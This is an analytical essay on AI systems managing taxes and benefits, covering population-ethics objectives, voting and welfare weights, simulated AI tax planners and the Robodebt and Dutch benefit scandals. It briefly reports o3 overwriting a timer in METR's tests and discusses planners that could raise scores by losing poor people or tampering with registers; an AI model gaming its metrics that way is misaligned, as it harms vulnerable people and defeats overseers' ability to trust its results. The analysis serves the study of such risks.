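Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Much of the debate is about which formula to use. The table applies four formulas to the five incomes, using income as a stand-in for wellbeing. The last column shows what happens if a sixth person joins with an income of 4 and nobody else's income changes.

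| Objective | All five people | Without the poorest | With a newcomer on 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Total | 50 | 48 | 54 |
| Worst-off person | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Critical level of 5 | 25 | 28 | 24 |

Average welfare rises when someone below the average leaves the population and falls when someone below it arrives. Kanbur and Mukherjee quote the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that average utilitarianism "cannot escape recommending the death of all those below the social mean". Averaging over whole lives, instead of over the people alive this year, partly answers this objection. Someone who dies young then stays in the calculation with a shorter and worse life, so the death normally lowers the average. But a manager that expected the children of poor families to have below-average lives could still raise the lifetime average by cutting child benefit until those families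 had fewer children. Official economic statistics also mostly describe the people present in a given year, so Cowen's objection would fully apply to a manager scored on them.

A total avoids this problem, because losing anyone with a life worth living lowers the score. However, a large enough number of barely tolerable lives can outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones. Two thousand people with a wellbeing of 1 have a higher total than ten people with a wellbeing of 100. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out an argument for it that does not begin from totals, which challenges the reply that the only mistake is adding up wellbeing. Adding ten people at 20 to ten people at 100 surely makes the outcome no worse, because the added people have lives worth living and harm nobody. Having all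 twenty at 65 instead seems better, because wellbeing is more equal and the average rises from 60 to 65. Twenty people at 65 are therefore better than ten at 100. Repeating the two steps leads eventually to an enormous population with lives barely worth living. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps, or deny that such populations can always be compared.

An AI economic manager that maximised total welfare would have reason to encourage births and immigration as long as each new person added more welfare than everyone else lost. Its decisions would also depend heavily on whose welfare it counted. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary hostile to utilitarianism, argues that if AI systems could feel pleasure, and produced more of it than humans from the same resources, maximising the total would favour giving the resources to them. The inference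 is valid, but nobody has shown that AI systems feel anything, and a government could limit the count to people.

The worst-off objective scores a society by its poorest member. In a fixed population, this directs attention to those who most need help, which is the usual defence of the objective. But when people can leave, the score also rises if the poorest person goes. If that person is at 2 and the next poorest is at 8, the departure raises the score from 2 to 8. A transfer could raise it by the same amount, but the others would have to give up 6 between them. The objective also gives the manager a reason to turn away anyone poorer than the poorest current resident, even if that newcomer would gain enormously from coming.

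Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount $c$ from each person's wellbeing before adding up:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - c).$$

*The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics* (Subramanian, 2023) discusses formulas of this kind, which philosophers have proposed to avoid the repugnant conclusion. If $c$ is 5, adding people at 1 never raises the score, however many are added. But a life between 0 and 5 also lowers the score, even though it is worth living. Adding twenty people at 4 lowers the score by 20, while adding one person in misery, at −10, lowers it by only 15, so the formula ranks adding the miserable person as the better option. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. In the table, the person on 2 is below the critical level, so their absence raises the score by 3.

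The total objective can go wrong in the same way just because of the units chosen. If the objective is the sum of the logarithms of the five incomes, measured in thousands of pounds, it is 10.4 with the poorest person and 9.7 without them, so losing them lowers the sum. In tens of thousands of pounds, the same incomes are 0.2, 0.8, 1, 1 and 2. The logarithm of 0.2 is negative, so losing the poorest person now raises the sum from −1.1 to 0.5. The choice of unit therefore determines whose lives add to the total, even though everyone's life is the same in both calculations.

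An economist could use this formula for years and never notice, because in a fixed population the unit does not matter. Changing it subtracts the same amount from every person's term, which leaves the ranking of policies as it was. Formal models often do hold the population fixed. In Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, for example, social welfare is a function

$$F(V_1, \dots, V_n)$$

of the welfare $V_i$ of people numbered from 1 to $n$. The tax simulations of the AI Economist, which tried two different objectives, likewise keep the same workers from start to finish. With $n$ fixed, average and total always rank policies the same way, and the worst-off score can rise only if the worst-off person gains. Most of the danger in the table disappears, but only because the model does not let anyone die, leave or drop off a register. A proof that some policy is best in such a model does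 not cover policies that change who is in the count.

Kasy asks whether the $n$ people should be citizens, residents, or all living people, and whether to count future generations and animals too. No economic data could answer these questions.

Philosophers have proved that, in several sets of plausible principles about populations, the principles cannot all hold together. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues from these results that no formula for a good outcome can respect all of our strong ethical intuitions. He concludes that neither systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives nor rigidly rule-based bureaucracies should use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. He proposes uncertainty about the objective instead, and proves lower limits on the amount of uncertainty that the impossibility results imply.

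One way to apply this idea would be to give the manager all four objectives in the table and let it act only when no score would fall. If new money became available, it could raise the poorest person's income from 2 to 5, which improves all four scores. It could not let that person drop out, because the total would fall. The rule has to cover all four scores, because a majority rule would allow the manager to remove the poorest person, which improves three of them.

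### Can a vote settle the objective?

Citizens might prefer to choose the manager's objective themselves, but the preferences of the majority may be inconsistent. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank three priorities for the manager. Parents put child benefit first, then pensions, then tax cuts. Pensioners put pensions first, then tax cuts, then child benefit. Workers without children put tax cuts first, then child benefit, then pensions. Two of the three groups prefer child benefit to pensions, two prefer pensions to tax cuts, and two prefer tax cuts to child benefit, so a majority would prefer a different priority whichever one the manager pursued.

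The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and consistent social ranking. If such a method follows unanimous preferences, and its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, then it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

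Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which contain no information about how strongly people feel or how much they stand to gain. A social welfare function escapes it by using that information. But someone then has to decide how one person's gain compares with another's loss, and that decision is political. Kasy expresses it with welfare weights. For a small change in policy, the change in social welfare is

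$$dF = \sum_i \omega_i \, dV_i,$$

where $dV_i$ is the gain or loss to person $i$ and $\omega_i$ is the weight on that person's welfare. Suppose a tax takes £1 from a rich person and delivers 80p to a poor one, with the rest lost in administration. The manager will approve it if a pound for the poor person has more than 1.25 times the weight of a pound for the rich one. Kasy points out that the reasoning also works in reverse. Anyone can take the policies that a government has chosen, work out which weights would justify them, and treat the result as a measure of whose interests have power. An AI economic manager would make that calculation easier, since its weights would be in its code.

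Kasy thinks much of what people describe as a conflict between machines and humans is really a conflict between whoever sets a machine's objective and everyone else. In one example close to welfare policy, employment agencies consider using algorithms to match unemployed people to jobs, and score the algorithms on how many matches lead to employment. If people also lose money for refusing a match, the system may raise its score by pushing them into work below their qualifications, where their skills and wages decline. Kasy proposes democratic control over the objectives of such systems, and over the data and computing power needed to pursue them. He wants the people affected to have a say at many levels of society, beyond national elections.

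His argument is strongest for private companies, which he regards as structurally unable to put general welfare ahead of profit. A government answers to voters, but ministers have interests of their own and can judge a system a success while it harms people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, which requires a system to pursue its operator's goals, from social alignment, which requires it to take account of everyone it affects. A minister who wants a lower poverty rate before an election, and gets one because claimants have fallen off the register, has a system that is directly aligned but socially misaligned. Better engineering would not help, because the system is doing what its operator wants.

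Korinek and Balwit also consider a perfectly altruistic operator who sets the system's goals for everyone's benefit. If the operator misjudges what society wants, or society changes its mind, the operator becomes a dictator. They see this as a serious risk where there is no democratic process to correct the error.

They accept that Arrow's theorem rules out a complete set of social preferences, and recommend working with an incomplete one. People who cannot agree on how to rank child benefit and pensions may still agree that both are better than letting claimants starve. On this definition, a system is socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings that society generally agrees on. Human rights are a familiar way of recording such agreements, since they exclude certain outcomes and leave the rest open. A right not to be removed from the people whose welfare the system counts could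 work similarly.

This would probably prevent some of the worst outcomes, but it gives little guidance on ordinary tax policy. Kasy observes that the decisions of AI systems almost always create winners and losers. Changing the top rate of tax clearly does, and general agreement on such a change is rare. Korinek and Balwit add that larger groups tend to agree on less. A manager that acted only on near-universal agreement would leave most taxes and benefits alone, so a government that wanted it to do more would have to settle the disagreements some other way.

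### What if the system succeeds?

Mökander and Schroeder leave those disagreements out of their thought experiment. Politicians agree to reduce inequality, and the AI system that sets the taxes succeeds. The system works properly, and nobody has secretly given it a private aim. Mökander and Schroeder still raise three objections, drawing on the sociologist Max Weber. Weber described a long historical process in which calculation and impersonal rules replace tradition and personal rule. He feared that it would leave people in an "iron cage" with little individual freedom.

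Mökander and Schroeder first object that the system pursues equality to the exclusion of competing values. They cite the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality can clash, so that complete equality requires limits on liberty. One reply is to add liberty to the goal, and Mökander and Schroeder expect any realistic goal to combine several measures. But combining measures requires weights, and people disagree about the weights for the same reasons they disagree about the values. A parliament also favours one value over another whenever it passes a budget, but its members can change the balance the following year without having to express it as a formula.

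The second objection concerns what people owe each other. Mökander and Schroeder suggest that citizens see their taxes as a contribution to society or to one another, and that this sense of obligation is not a means to some further end. Their system would estimate how much it could extract from each group and adjust the tax schedule accordingly. Taxpayers might think of paying as doing their share, but the system would treat them as sources of revenue with known response rates. Existing tax authorities also study how people respond to taxes, so the difference is partly one of degree. Mökander and Schroeder concede that taxation is only one part of life and that people could go on valuing each other in other ways, but they regard it as a large part of people's political life that shapes their sense of fairness.

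Their third objection, that the system undermines people's ability to determine their own lives, seems the most serious for an AI economic manager. The system in the example adjusts people's preferences as well as their taxes, yet the democratic case for it depended on citizens having chosen its goal. If the system can increase support for that goal, later support is no longer independent evidence that people want it, and an election cannot provide the correction that Korinek and Balwit rely on. Mökander and Schroeder cite research showing that voters often go against their own interests on tax, which could make such influence seem to be for their own good.

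Mökander and Schroeder argue that transparency rules and better engineering help when systems fail but cannot resolve these objections, and may make them worse by extending the same habit of managing society by calculation. That seems too sweeping for the third objection. A law barring the system from collecting data on political attitudes, or from using such data to choose policies, would limit its power to shape those attitudes.

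### Is an impersonal system fairer?

*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) treats the impersonality of automation as an advantage. It starts from a theory of freedom associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their choices at will. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness could end at any time. On a much smaller scale, a benefit claimant whose payment depends on a caseworker's judgement is in a similar position, and has reason to defer even to a generous caseworker. Software has no moods or will of its own, so nobody has to please it. The paper also argues that automation promotes equality, because a program cannot apply a rule in bad faith to help friends.

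They anticipate the reply that software simply carries out the will of whoever designed it, so they set three conditions. Elected representatives, or people answerable to them, should introduce the system, citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and it should give weight only to factors everyone can accept. A bank's lending algorithm fails these tests because its customers have no say in it.

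Their defence covers administering, enforcing and adjudicating law, but not choosing what the law should be. The unpredictability of an optimised tax and the third condition are both obstacles to extending it that far. When software applies a rule that parliament has debated, a citizen who contests the decision can appeal to the reasons for the rule. If an AI economic manager sets a tax rate of 27 per cent because that rate scored highest, the score is the only reason for it. A taxpayer who accepts the objective may be satisfied with that, but one who thinks it gives the wrong people too much weight would have to contest the objective itself.

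Sparks and Jayaram are also uneasy about their own conclusion. People can blame or resent an official who treats them badly, and the official can feel it. They think this mutual vulnerability may be part of what makes a community democratic. Nobody can sensibly resent a program, and its designers can claim, sometimes truthfully, that they could not have foreseen the result. With an AI economic manager, the minister could blame the system, the designers could blame the objective, and the legislators could blame the minister's advice.

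Mökander and Schroeder agree that automation reduces arbitrary power, but they see a benefit in the inconsistency it removes. Officials who overlook a late form or decline to enforce a harsh rule have softened the effect of many laws. If every law took effect as written, people might find that they don't like their laws very much. In the five-person example, a sympathetic official might have kept the poorest person on the register despite a missing document.

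That discovery might be useful. If harsh rules survive because officials quietly fail to apply them, consistent enforcement would give voters a reason to change the rules. Mökander and Schroeder see a similar benefit in written goals. The political theorist Josh Simons argues that algorithms force institutions to decide deliberately on matters that had seemed merely technical. A review of his work in Boston Review (2024) presents this as a way to promote political equality.

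But writing an objective down exposes only the choices that people know to look for. In "Reduce the share of residents below the poverty line", the word "residents" determines whether a family that has emigrated still counts. The formula also needs a rule for people who have died and for people whose paperwork has lapsed. A public debate would probably concern where to set the poverty line, and a legislator could approve the formula without realising that it contained such a rule. The people with most at stake in that rule may have no part in the debate, because the dead cannot vote and emigrants may have lost the right to.

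## What have AI planners done in simulated economies?

An AI planner sets policy in a simulated economy, where it can learn by trial and error without authority over real people. The best-known is the AI Economist, which a team from Harvard University and the software company Salesforce developed to design income taxes. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained it alongside simulated workers who learned to respond to the taxes it set.

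### Workers, houses and taxes

The main simulation is called Gather-Trade-Build. Four or ten workers move around a grid on which some squares produce wood or stone. They can gather these materials, trade them for coins, or use one unit of each to build a house. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on a building skill that stays the same throughout a run. Every action also costs labour. Each worker tries to maximise utility,

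$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - L,$$

where $C$ is the number of coins the worker has, $L$ is the total labour so far, and $\eta$ controls how quickly extra coins lose value. Nobody programmed the workers to choose particular jobs, but they specialised anyway. Those with low building skill gathered materials and sold them, and those with high skill bought materials and built houses.

A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets with fixed boundaries. Each rate must be a multiple of 5 per cent, from 0 to 100, so there are about 1.8 billion possible tax schedules. At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can see market prices and the workers' incomes and possessions, but not their skills.

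Zheng and colleagues tried two objectives. One multiplies equality by productivity:

$$\left(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}G\right) \times \sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of workers and $G$ is the Gini index of their coins. This guards against levelling down. Four workers with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins score 66.7, while four with 10 coins each score only 40. However, the formula doesn't count labour, so the planner gets no credit if workers earn the same coins with half the effort.

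The other objective is a weighted average of the workers' utilities,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega_i u_i,$$

in which the weights $\omega_i$ add up to 1 and are inversely proportional to each worker's coins. A worker with 10 coins therefore counts four times as much as one with 40. Zheng and colleagues call this objective utilitarian, although utilitarians usually give everyone the same weight. It does take account of labour, because labour reduces utility.

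### Training both sides at once

The workers' best behaviour and the planner's best taxes depend on each other. If both sides start from scratch, they can easily mislead each other. A worker who faces high taxes before learning how to earn anything may find that every kind of work lowers utility, and so learn to do nothing. The planner would then be adjusting taxes for workers who had stopped working.

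The training therefore had stages. For the first 50 million steps there were no taxes, and the cost of labour rose gradually. The second stage, which lasted a billion steps, introduced taxes with a cap on rates that rose gradually. A term in the planner's training objective rewarded randomness, so that the workers experienced many tax schedules. As this term weakened, the planner began to optimise. When the researchers let it start optimising too early, it failed to improve its score.

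The second stage amounts to ten million tax years, at 100 steps a year. No real population could live through that, and taxes in many of those years were deliberately random. An AI economic manager trained in a similar way would have to learn almost entirely in simulation, so its decisions could depend heavily on how well the simulation represented real people.

### The comparison with Saez

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a standard result in tax theory. In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best marginal tax rate at an income of $z$:

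$$\tau(z) = \frac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + a(z)\,e(z)}.$$

$G(z)$ is the weight the government gives to the welfare of people earning more than $z$ (not the Gini index). The term $a(z)$ describes the shape of the income distribution and is larger when fewer people earn well above $z$. The elasticity $e(z)$ measures how much people's incomes respond when they can keep more of each extra coin. A higher rate raises more money from people earning above $z$ but discourages them from earning, and the formula balances these two effects.

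The first test was a simple economy that fits the theory's assumptions. A hundred workers each decided once how long to work, and nobody's choice affected anyone else. The planner arrived at nearly the same tax schedule as Saez's formula, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the training method works, because the planner came close to the known answer without using the formula.

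In Gather-Trade-Build, the planner did better than the Saez formula. On the map that Zheng and colleagues studied most closely, its weighted-utility score was more than 8 per cent higher with four workers and 2 per cent higher with ten. Its score on equality times productivity was more than 12 per cent higher with four workers and 8.6 per cent higher with ten. The comparison was reasonably fair to the formula, since the researchers tried many values of the elasticity and kept the one that worked best. But both gains were smaller with ten workers than with four, and a national economy has far more workers than that.

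Saez's formula fell short mainly because it treats people's responses as independent. When the planner raised the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled builder bought fewer materials. Prices fell, and the poorest workers earned less, although their incomes were far below that bracket. A standard statistical estimate put the elasticity at 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. If $G(z)$ is 0.4 and $a(z)$ is 2, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 cuts the recommended tax rate from 26 per cent to 9 per cent. A government could therefore estimate the elasticity by standard methods and still set a rate almost three times too high, because one group's spending affects another group's income.

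Zheng and colleagues claim that their method avoids the Lucas critique, the objection that people change their behaviour when policy changes. This is largely right inside the simulation, because the workers keep learning as taxes change. But the workers' goals and their few ways of earning money never change. If real taxpayers want something else or can do something the simulated workers cannot, the planner will have learned from workers who respond to taxes differently than real people do.

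### Tax gaming and unexplained schedules

The workers also learned to reduce their tax by moving income between years. Suppose the tax rate is zero on the first 40 coins of a year's income, 60 per cent on income between 40 and 160, and 20 per cent above that. A worker who earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 132 in tax. One who earns 40 in the first year and 260 in the second has the same total income but pays 92. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming. It is different from tax evasion, which was impossible because the workers could not hide income.

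High earners learned to do this on their own. The researchers did not see it under their version of the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income, so bunching income into one year tends to increase the tax owed. The AI planner's rates rose and fell as income increased. In the four-worker economy, they were highest between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side. The planner lost more revenue as tax gaming increased, but it still collected more than any of the alternatives, so it had little reason to remove the opportunity. A real government might object that this favours people who can choose when to be paid, but neither objective accounts for that kind of fairness.

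The schedules also varied a good deal with the setting and the objective. When the researchers repeated the training in the same setting, the planner usually found a similar schedule. The median distance between two schedules was 0.15, compared with 0.57 when the setting or the objective differed. On a map divided by water, the best rates depended on which workers started in the half with more resources. With ten workers on the more open map, overall rates were lower when the objective was equality times productivity. That would make sense for an objective that does not include rest, but Zheng and colleagues do not offer this explanation, and write that the complexity of these economies makes it impossible to explain the schedules intuitively.

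They regard the variation as evidence that the planner adapts to its circumstances, which seems fair when the planner manages only a simulated economy. A finance ministry would have to decide which simulation resembled its country. If it chose badly, it would get a schedule suited to a different economy, and its officials might not be able to tell from the schedule itself.

In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of research on AI-designed economic rules, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) argue that voters would be unlikely to accept the AI Economist's tax plan. They describe it as setting marginal rates above 50 per cent at every income level and up to 80 per cent for people on lower incomes. Simulated workers could not vote against such rates or move abroad to escape them. David Parkes worked on both the review and the AI Economist.

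The ethics section of the 2022 paper acknowledges two main dangers. Someone could manipulate a larger version of the system to increase inequality and attribute the outcome to an AI system. A simulation that, through ignorance or malice, represented some communities or workers poorly could also produce biased recommendations. The researchers released their code and ask for inspectable code and full transparency in any future application. Two outside reviewers, an academic lawyer and an AI specialist at the World Economic Forum, raised no further concerns about publication. The section does not discuss the harm an unmanipulated planner could do by effectively pursuing an incomplete objective. Elsewhere in the paper, Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real-world policy.

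### Rules tested on people

The researchers had already tried one of their tax policies on people. In an earlier version of the work, Zheng, Trott and colleagues' *The AI Economist* (2020), the planner was trained to maximise equality times productivity, and it beat Saez's method by 16 per cent on that measure when the workers were software. When people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website played for money under the policy, without adjustment, it scored similarly to Saez's on the same measure and better on welfare weighted towards the poor.

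Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, used people's votes as the objective in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Their participants played an investment game in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received identical amounts of 2 to 10 coins each. Players could keep their coins or put some into a shared fund, which grew by 60 per cent. A redistribution rule then decided how much of the fund each player got back.

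The three standard rules used for comparison give quite different results. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Basis for payment | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
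| Liberal egalitarian | Share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Equal shares give everyone a reason to contribute nothing and take a share of what others put in. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards poorer players for giving what they can, but the rich player in this example puts in 5 coins and gets back only half of that. When endowments were very unequal, rich players contributed little under this rule, which left less for everybody.

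To find a more popular rule, the researchers recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate them. An AI planner then learned which payments would win the most votes from these imitation players. New human participants played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use for four more rounds. Each rule's chance of being used equaled its share of the group's votes, so players had good reason to vote honestly. The researchers repeated the process, using the new data to improve the imitation players.

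The planner's final rule won 513 of 776 votes against the strict egalitarian rule (66.2 per cent), 450 of 740 against the libertarian rule (60.8 per cent) and 951 of 1,744 against the liberal egalitarian rule (54.5 per cent). Its share against the liberal egalitarian rule was 64.5 per cent when everyone started with the same amount, but 47.4 per cent, not reliably different from half, when starting amounts were most unequal.

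It also beat human designers. The researchers trained 61 former players for about an hour to act as referees and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Among 244 new participants, 62.4 per cent preferred the AI planner's rule. The referees had not rewarded poorer players enough for contributing a large share of what they had. They had far less training than the software, although they had a lifetime's experience of what people think is fair.

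Koster and colleagues also showed how a faulty model of people can do harm. They trained a second planner with simulated players who were perfectly self-interested, whereas the first had been trained with players who imitated humans. When endowments were unequal, the second planner paid almost everything to the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. With real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and groups ended up with less in total than under the first planner. The poorer players lost out too, and 57.2 per cent of 736 participants voted for the first planner. When endowments were equal, the two planners differed very little, so testing only equal groups would not have revealed the problem.

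This game was played for only a few pounds, but it is some of the best evidence here about people. A planner that did well with simulated players left real players worse off than an available alternative. Koster and colleagues recognise that majority voting can also harm minorities, and say their results do not support "AI government". Tacchetti and colleagues add that people who know a planner is learning from them might change their behaviour to influence its final policy. Taxpayers would have much more money at stake than the players did.

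### Planners built on language models

Two studies from 2025 replaced reinforcement-trained neural networks with language models, which can reason about tax in ordinary words. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave up to 100 simulated workers personal descriptions based on US census data. One worker was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who felt that high taxes punished success. Each worker chose how many hours to work, and another copy of the same small model adjusted the tax rates based on how earlier rates had performed. Tax revenue again went back to everyone in equal shares.

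According to the abstract, the planner improved welfare relative to Saez's approach, but in the detailed results Saez's approach scored higher in both settings. With seven tax brackets, the planner's welfare score was 93 per cent higher than under the US schedule, while a search based on Saez's approach raised it by 114 per cent. In this setting, a language model judged whether each worker was satisfied, and dissatisfaction carried a large penalty, so much of the planner's gain may have come from choosing taxes that suited the workers' written opinions.

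The study also suggests that changing taxes quickly can reduce welfare. The planner reached 62.3 per cent of the best possible welfare when the tax year lasted 8 steps, compared with 90 per cent when it lasted 128. It had roughly the same number of chances to change taxes in both cases, so the gap probably arose because workers needed time to adjust.

In another experiment, workers elected the planner from among themselves. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other and kept their own utility at around 8,000, while the third had about 25 per cent less, although nobody had programmed them to exploit a minority. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or gradually fell depending on who had won.

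*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months. Language models decided how much each household would work and spend, and another set the tax rates. The tax-setting model's instructions listed incomes, wealth, productivity and equality, and told it to build the society "that you consider best for society". The researchers scored it on equality times productivity. By that measure, it did better over the long term than Saez's system, US federal rates or no taxes, and it usually kept this lead when they changed the underlying language model.

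Inflation settled at about 8 per cent under the planner, higher than under Saez's system. At that rate, prices more than double in a decade, and a pension fixed in cash loses over half its value. Wang and colleagues call the rate healthy compared with the volatile inflation they saw without taxes. But the planner's printed instructions contain no information about prices, and inflation is not part of its score. A worse problem may be that the study measures productivity by households' wealth in money, without correcting for rising prices. If wages and savings rise along with prices, the score can improve although nobody can buy more than before.

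The two main tax simulations give opposite results for an economy without taxes. Having no taxes always gave the highest productivity in the AI Economist's simulation, Gather-Trade-Build, but the lowest in TaxAgent's. The studies measure productivity differently, which may explain some of this, but they also make different assumptions about the economy. In Gather-Trade-Build, a builder gets a fixed price for every house, no matter how many houses there are. In TaxAgent, unsold goods push down wages and prices, so redistribution can help by supporting spending. An AI planner could learn nearly opposite lessons about taxation depending on which simulation it was trained in.

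### What the planners could not do

These studies show that AI can find high-scoring tax schedules in small simulated economies, sometimes better than those from established theory. They provide much less evidence about whether an AI economic manager would be safe, because most of the dangerous options were unavailable to the AI.

| Study | Population | Who received the money | Could anyone die or leave? |
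|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 4 or 10 simulated workers in the main economy | Everyone equally | No |
| Koster and colleagues | Groups of 4 people | The planner decided | Players could drop out, but the analysis excluded their games |
| Karten and colleagues | Up to 100 simulated workers | Everyone equally | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 simulated households | Everyone equally | No |

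An AI economic manager would control both taxes and payments, but the planner in the three tax studies chose only the taxes. A fixed rule paid everyone the same amount, so the planner could not cut off anyone's support. In the study by Koster and colleagues, the planner did decide on payments, and it learned to return almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Participants liked this, and it was reasonable in the game, because everyone received coins each round and the program had an exact record of how many. A government does not know exactly how much each person is able to earn. Under a similar rule, someone too ill to work but recorded as fit would look like a person refusing to contribute.

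The fixed populations also hide a flaw in both of the AI Economist's objectives, which is that losing the poorest person can raise the score. For the five people in the earlier example, with incomes of 2, 8, 10, 10 and 20, equality times productivity is 31. It rises to 36 if the poorest person disappears and to 37 if 3 is moved from the richest to the poorest, so the transfer scores only slightly better. The weighted average is meant to favour the poor, but it scores the loss of the poorest person above the transfer. With income standing in for utility, it starts at 5.7 and rises to 8.6 with the transfer, but to 10.7 if the poorest person disappears. Zheng and colleagues' planner could never raise its score this way, because every worker remained until the end of each run. A worker with no coins could carry on with the same skill as before, so the planner could not learn that poverty makes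 people ill or kills them.

The tax planners also could not interfere with their own scores, because they could only set tax rates and the program counted every coin correctly. They had no equivalent of the timer that o3 overwrote in METR's tests. A real manager would depend on tax returns and benefit registers, and might control the forms and checks that produce them.

Researchers can change some of these limits. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later study that used the AI Economist in a simulation of the Covid-19 pandemic, where people could die. The planner balanced public health against the economy and proposed a policy that the model predicted would minimise deaths without too large a fall in employment. A similar experiment could give a planner control of both taxes and benefits in a world where poor people might die, emigrate or drop off the register, and score it on the people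 who remained. If the planner learned to drive poor people out, that would be direct evidence of the danger. If it didn't, the result would be less informative, because the AI Economist's tax schedules changed whenever the researchers changed its world.

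## What happened when governments automated tax and benefit decisions?

Unlike the workers in those simulations, real benefit claimants can miss a letter or lose a home. Several governments have used software to decide, or help decide, who receives money and who has to pay it back. None of these systems went beyond level 3 on the scale of authority, so they are evidence about only part of what an AI economic manager would do.

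### Australia's averaging error

In Australia, the benefit a person receives depends on what they earn each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid them over a whole year. From 2015 to 2019, the government's Robodebt scheme filled this gap by dividing the year's earnings equally among its 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging. If the average was higher than the earnings a person had reported while on benefits, the scheme treated the difference as undeclared income. The person then had to find payslips to disprove this. Some were years old, because the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator.

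Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. A student claims it for 13 fortnights and correctly reports earning nothing. She then stops claiming and works for the other 13 fortnights of the year, earning A$1,600 in each. Her earnings for the year are A$20,800, an average of A$800 a fortnight. Based on that average, she should have received only A$175 a fortnight while studying, so the calculation shows an overpayment of A$325 in each of those 13 fortnights, and she gets a bill for A$4,225 that she doesn't owe.

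Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written by someone who prepared an expert report for the Royal Commission, says averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. People with irregular work are also more likely to need benefits for part of a year, so the method was least accurate for many of the people it covered.

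*Accountability and justice*, the report of an Australian Senate inquiry, estimates that Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister's statement on the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000. According to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, mothers testified that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

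The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept treating averaged income as sufficient proof of a debt until November 2019, according to the catalogue summary of *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Some people won appeals in the meantime, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging. Each decision corrected one person's debt but left the rule in place for everyone else. The scheme stopped only after a case in the Federal Court, and in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the affected debts to zero.

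Australia had also planned safeguards for vulnerable people. Markers on their files were meant to exclude them from the scheme or get them extra help, but staff inconsistently applied the markers, which often lapsed.

The software did what officials wanted. They chose averaging, made claimants disprove the result, and carried on when tribunals rejected it. They also had a financial target. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says the scheme was part of a package intended to save A$1.5 billion over five years, while its eventual costs included A$971 million across government agencies and A$1.2 billion in debt settlement. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also criticised several public officials, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, for failing to look into averaging properly, as JURIST's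 *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports. A correct program would have needed fortnightly earnings, which the government often did not have. The government could have asked employers for them, but the cost would have reduced the savings.

### Suspicion in the Netherlands, accusation in Michigan

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with high scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that officials received no explanation for a high score. They therefore began each review with a suspicion but could not check the reasons for it.

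A self-learning system selected cases for examination, but officials also opened fraud investigations into whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency. They stopped the parents' payments before establishing what any one of them had done. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh say that the system wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families, which probably gives it too much of the blame.

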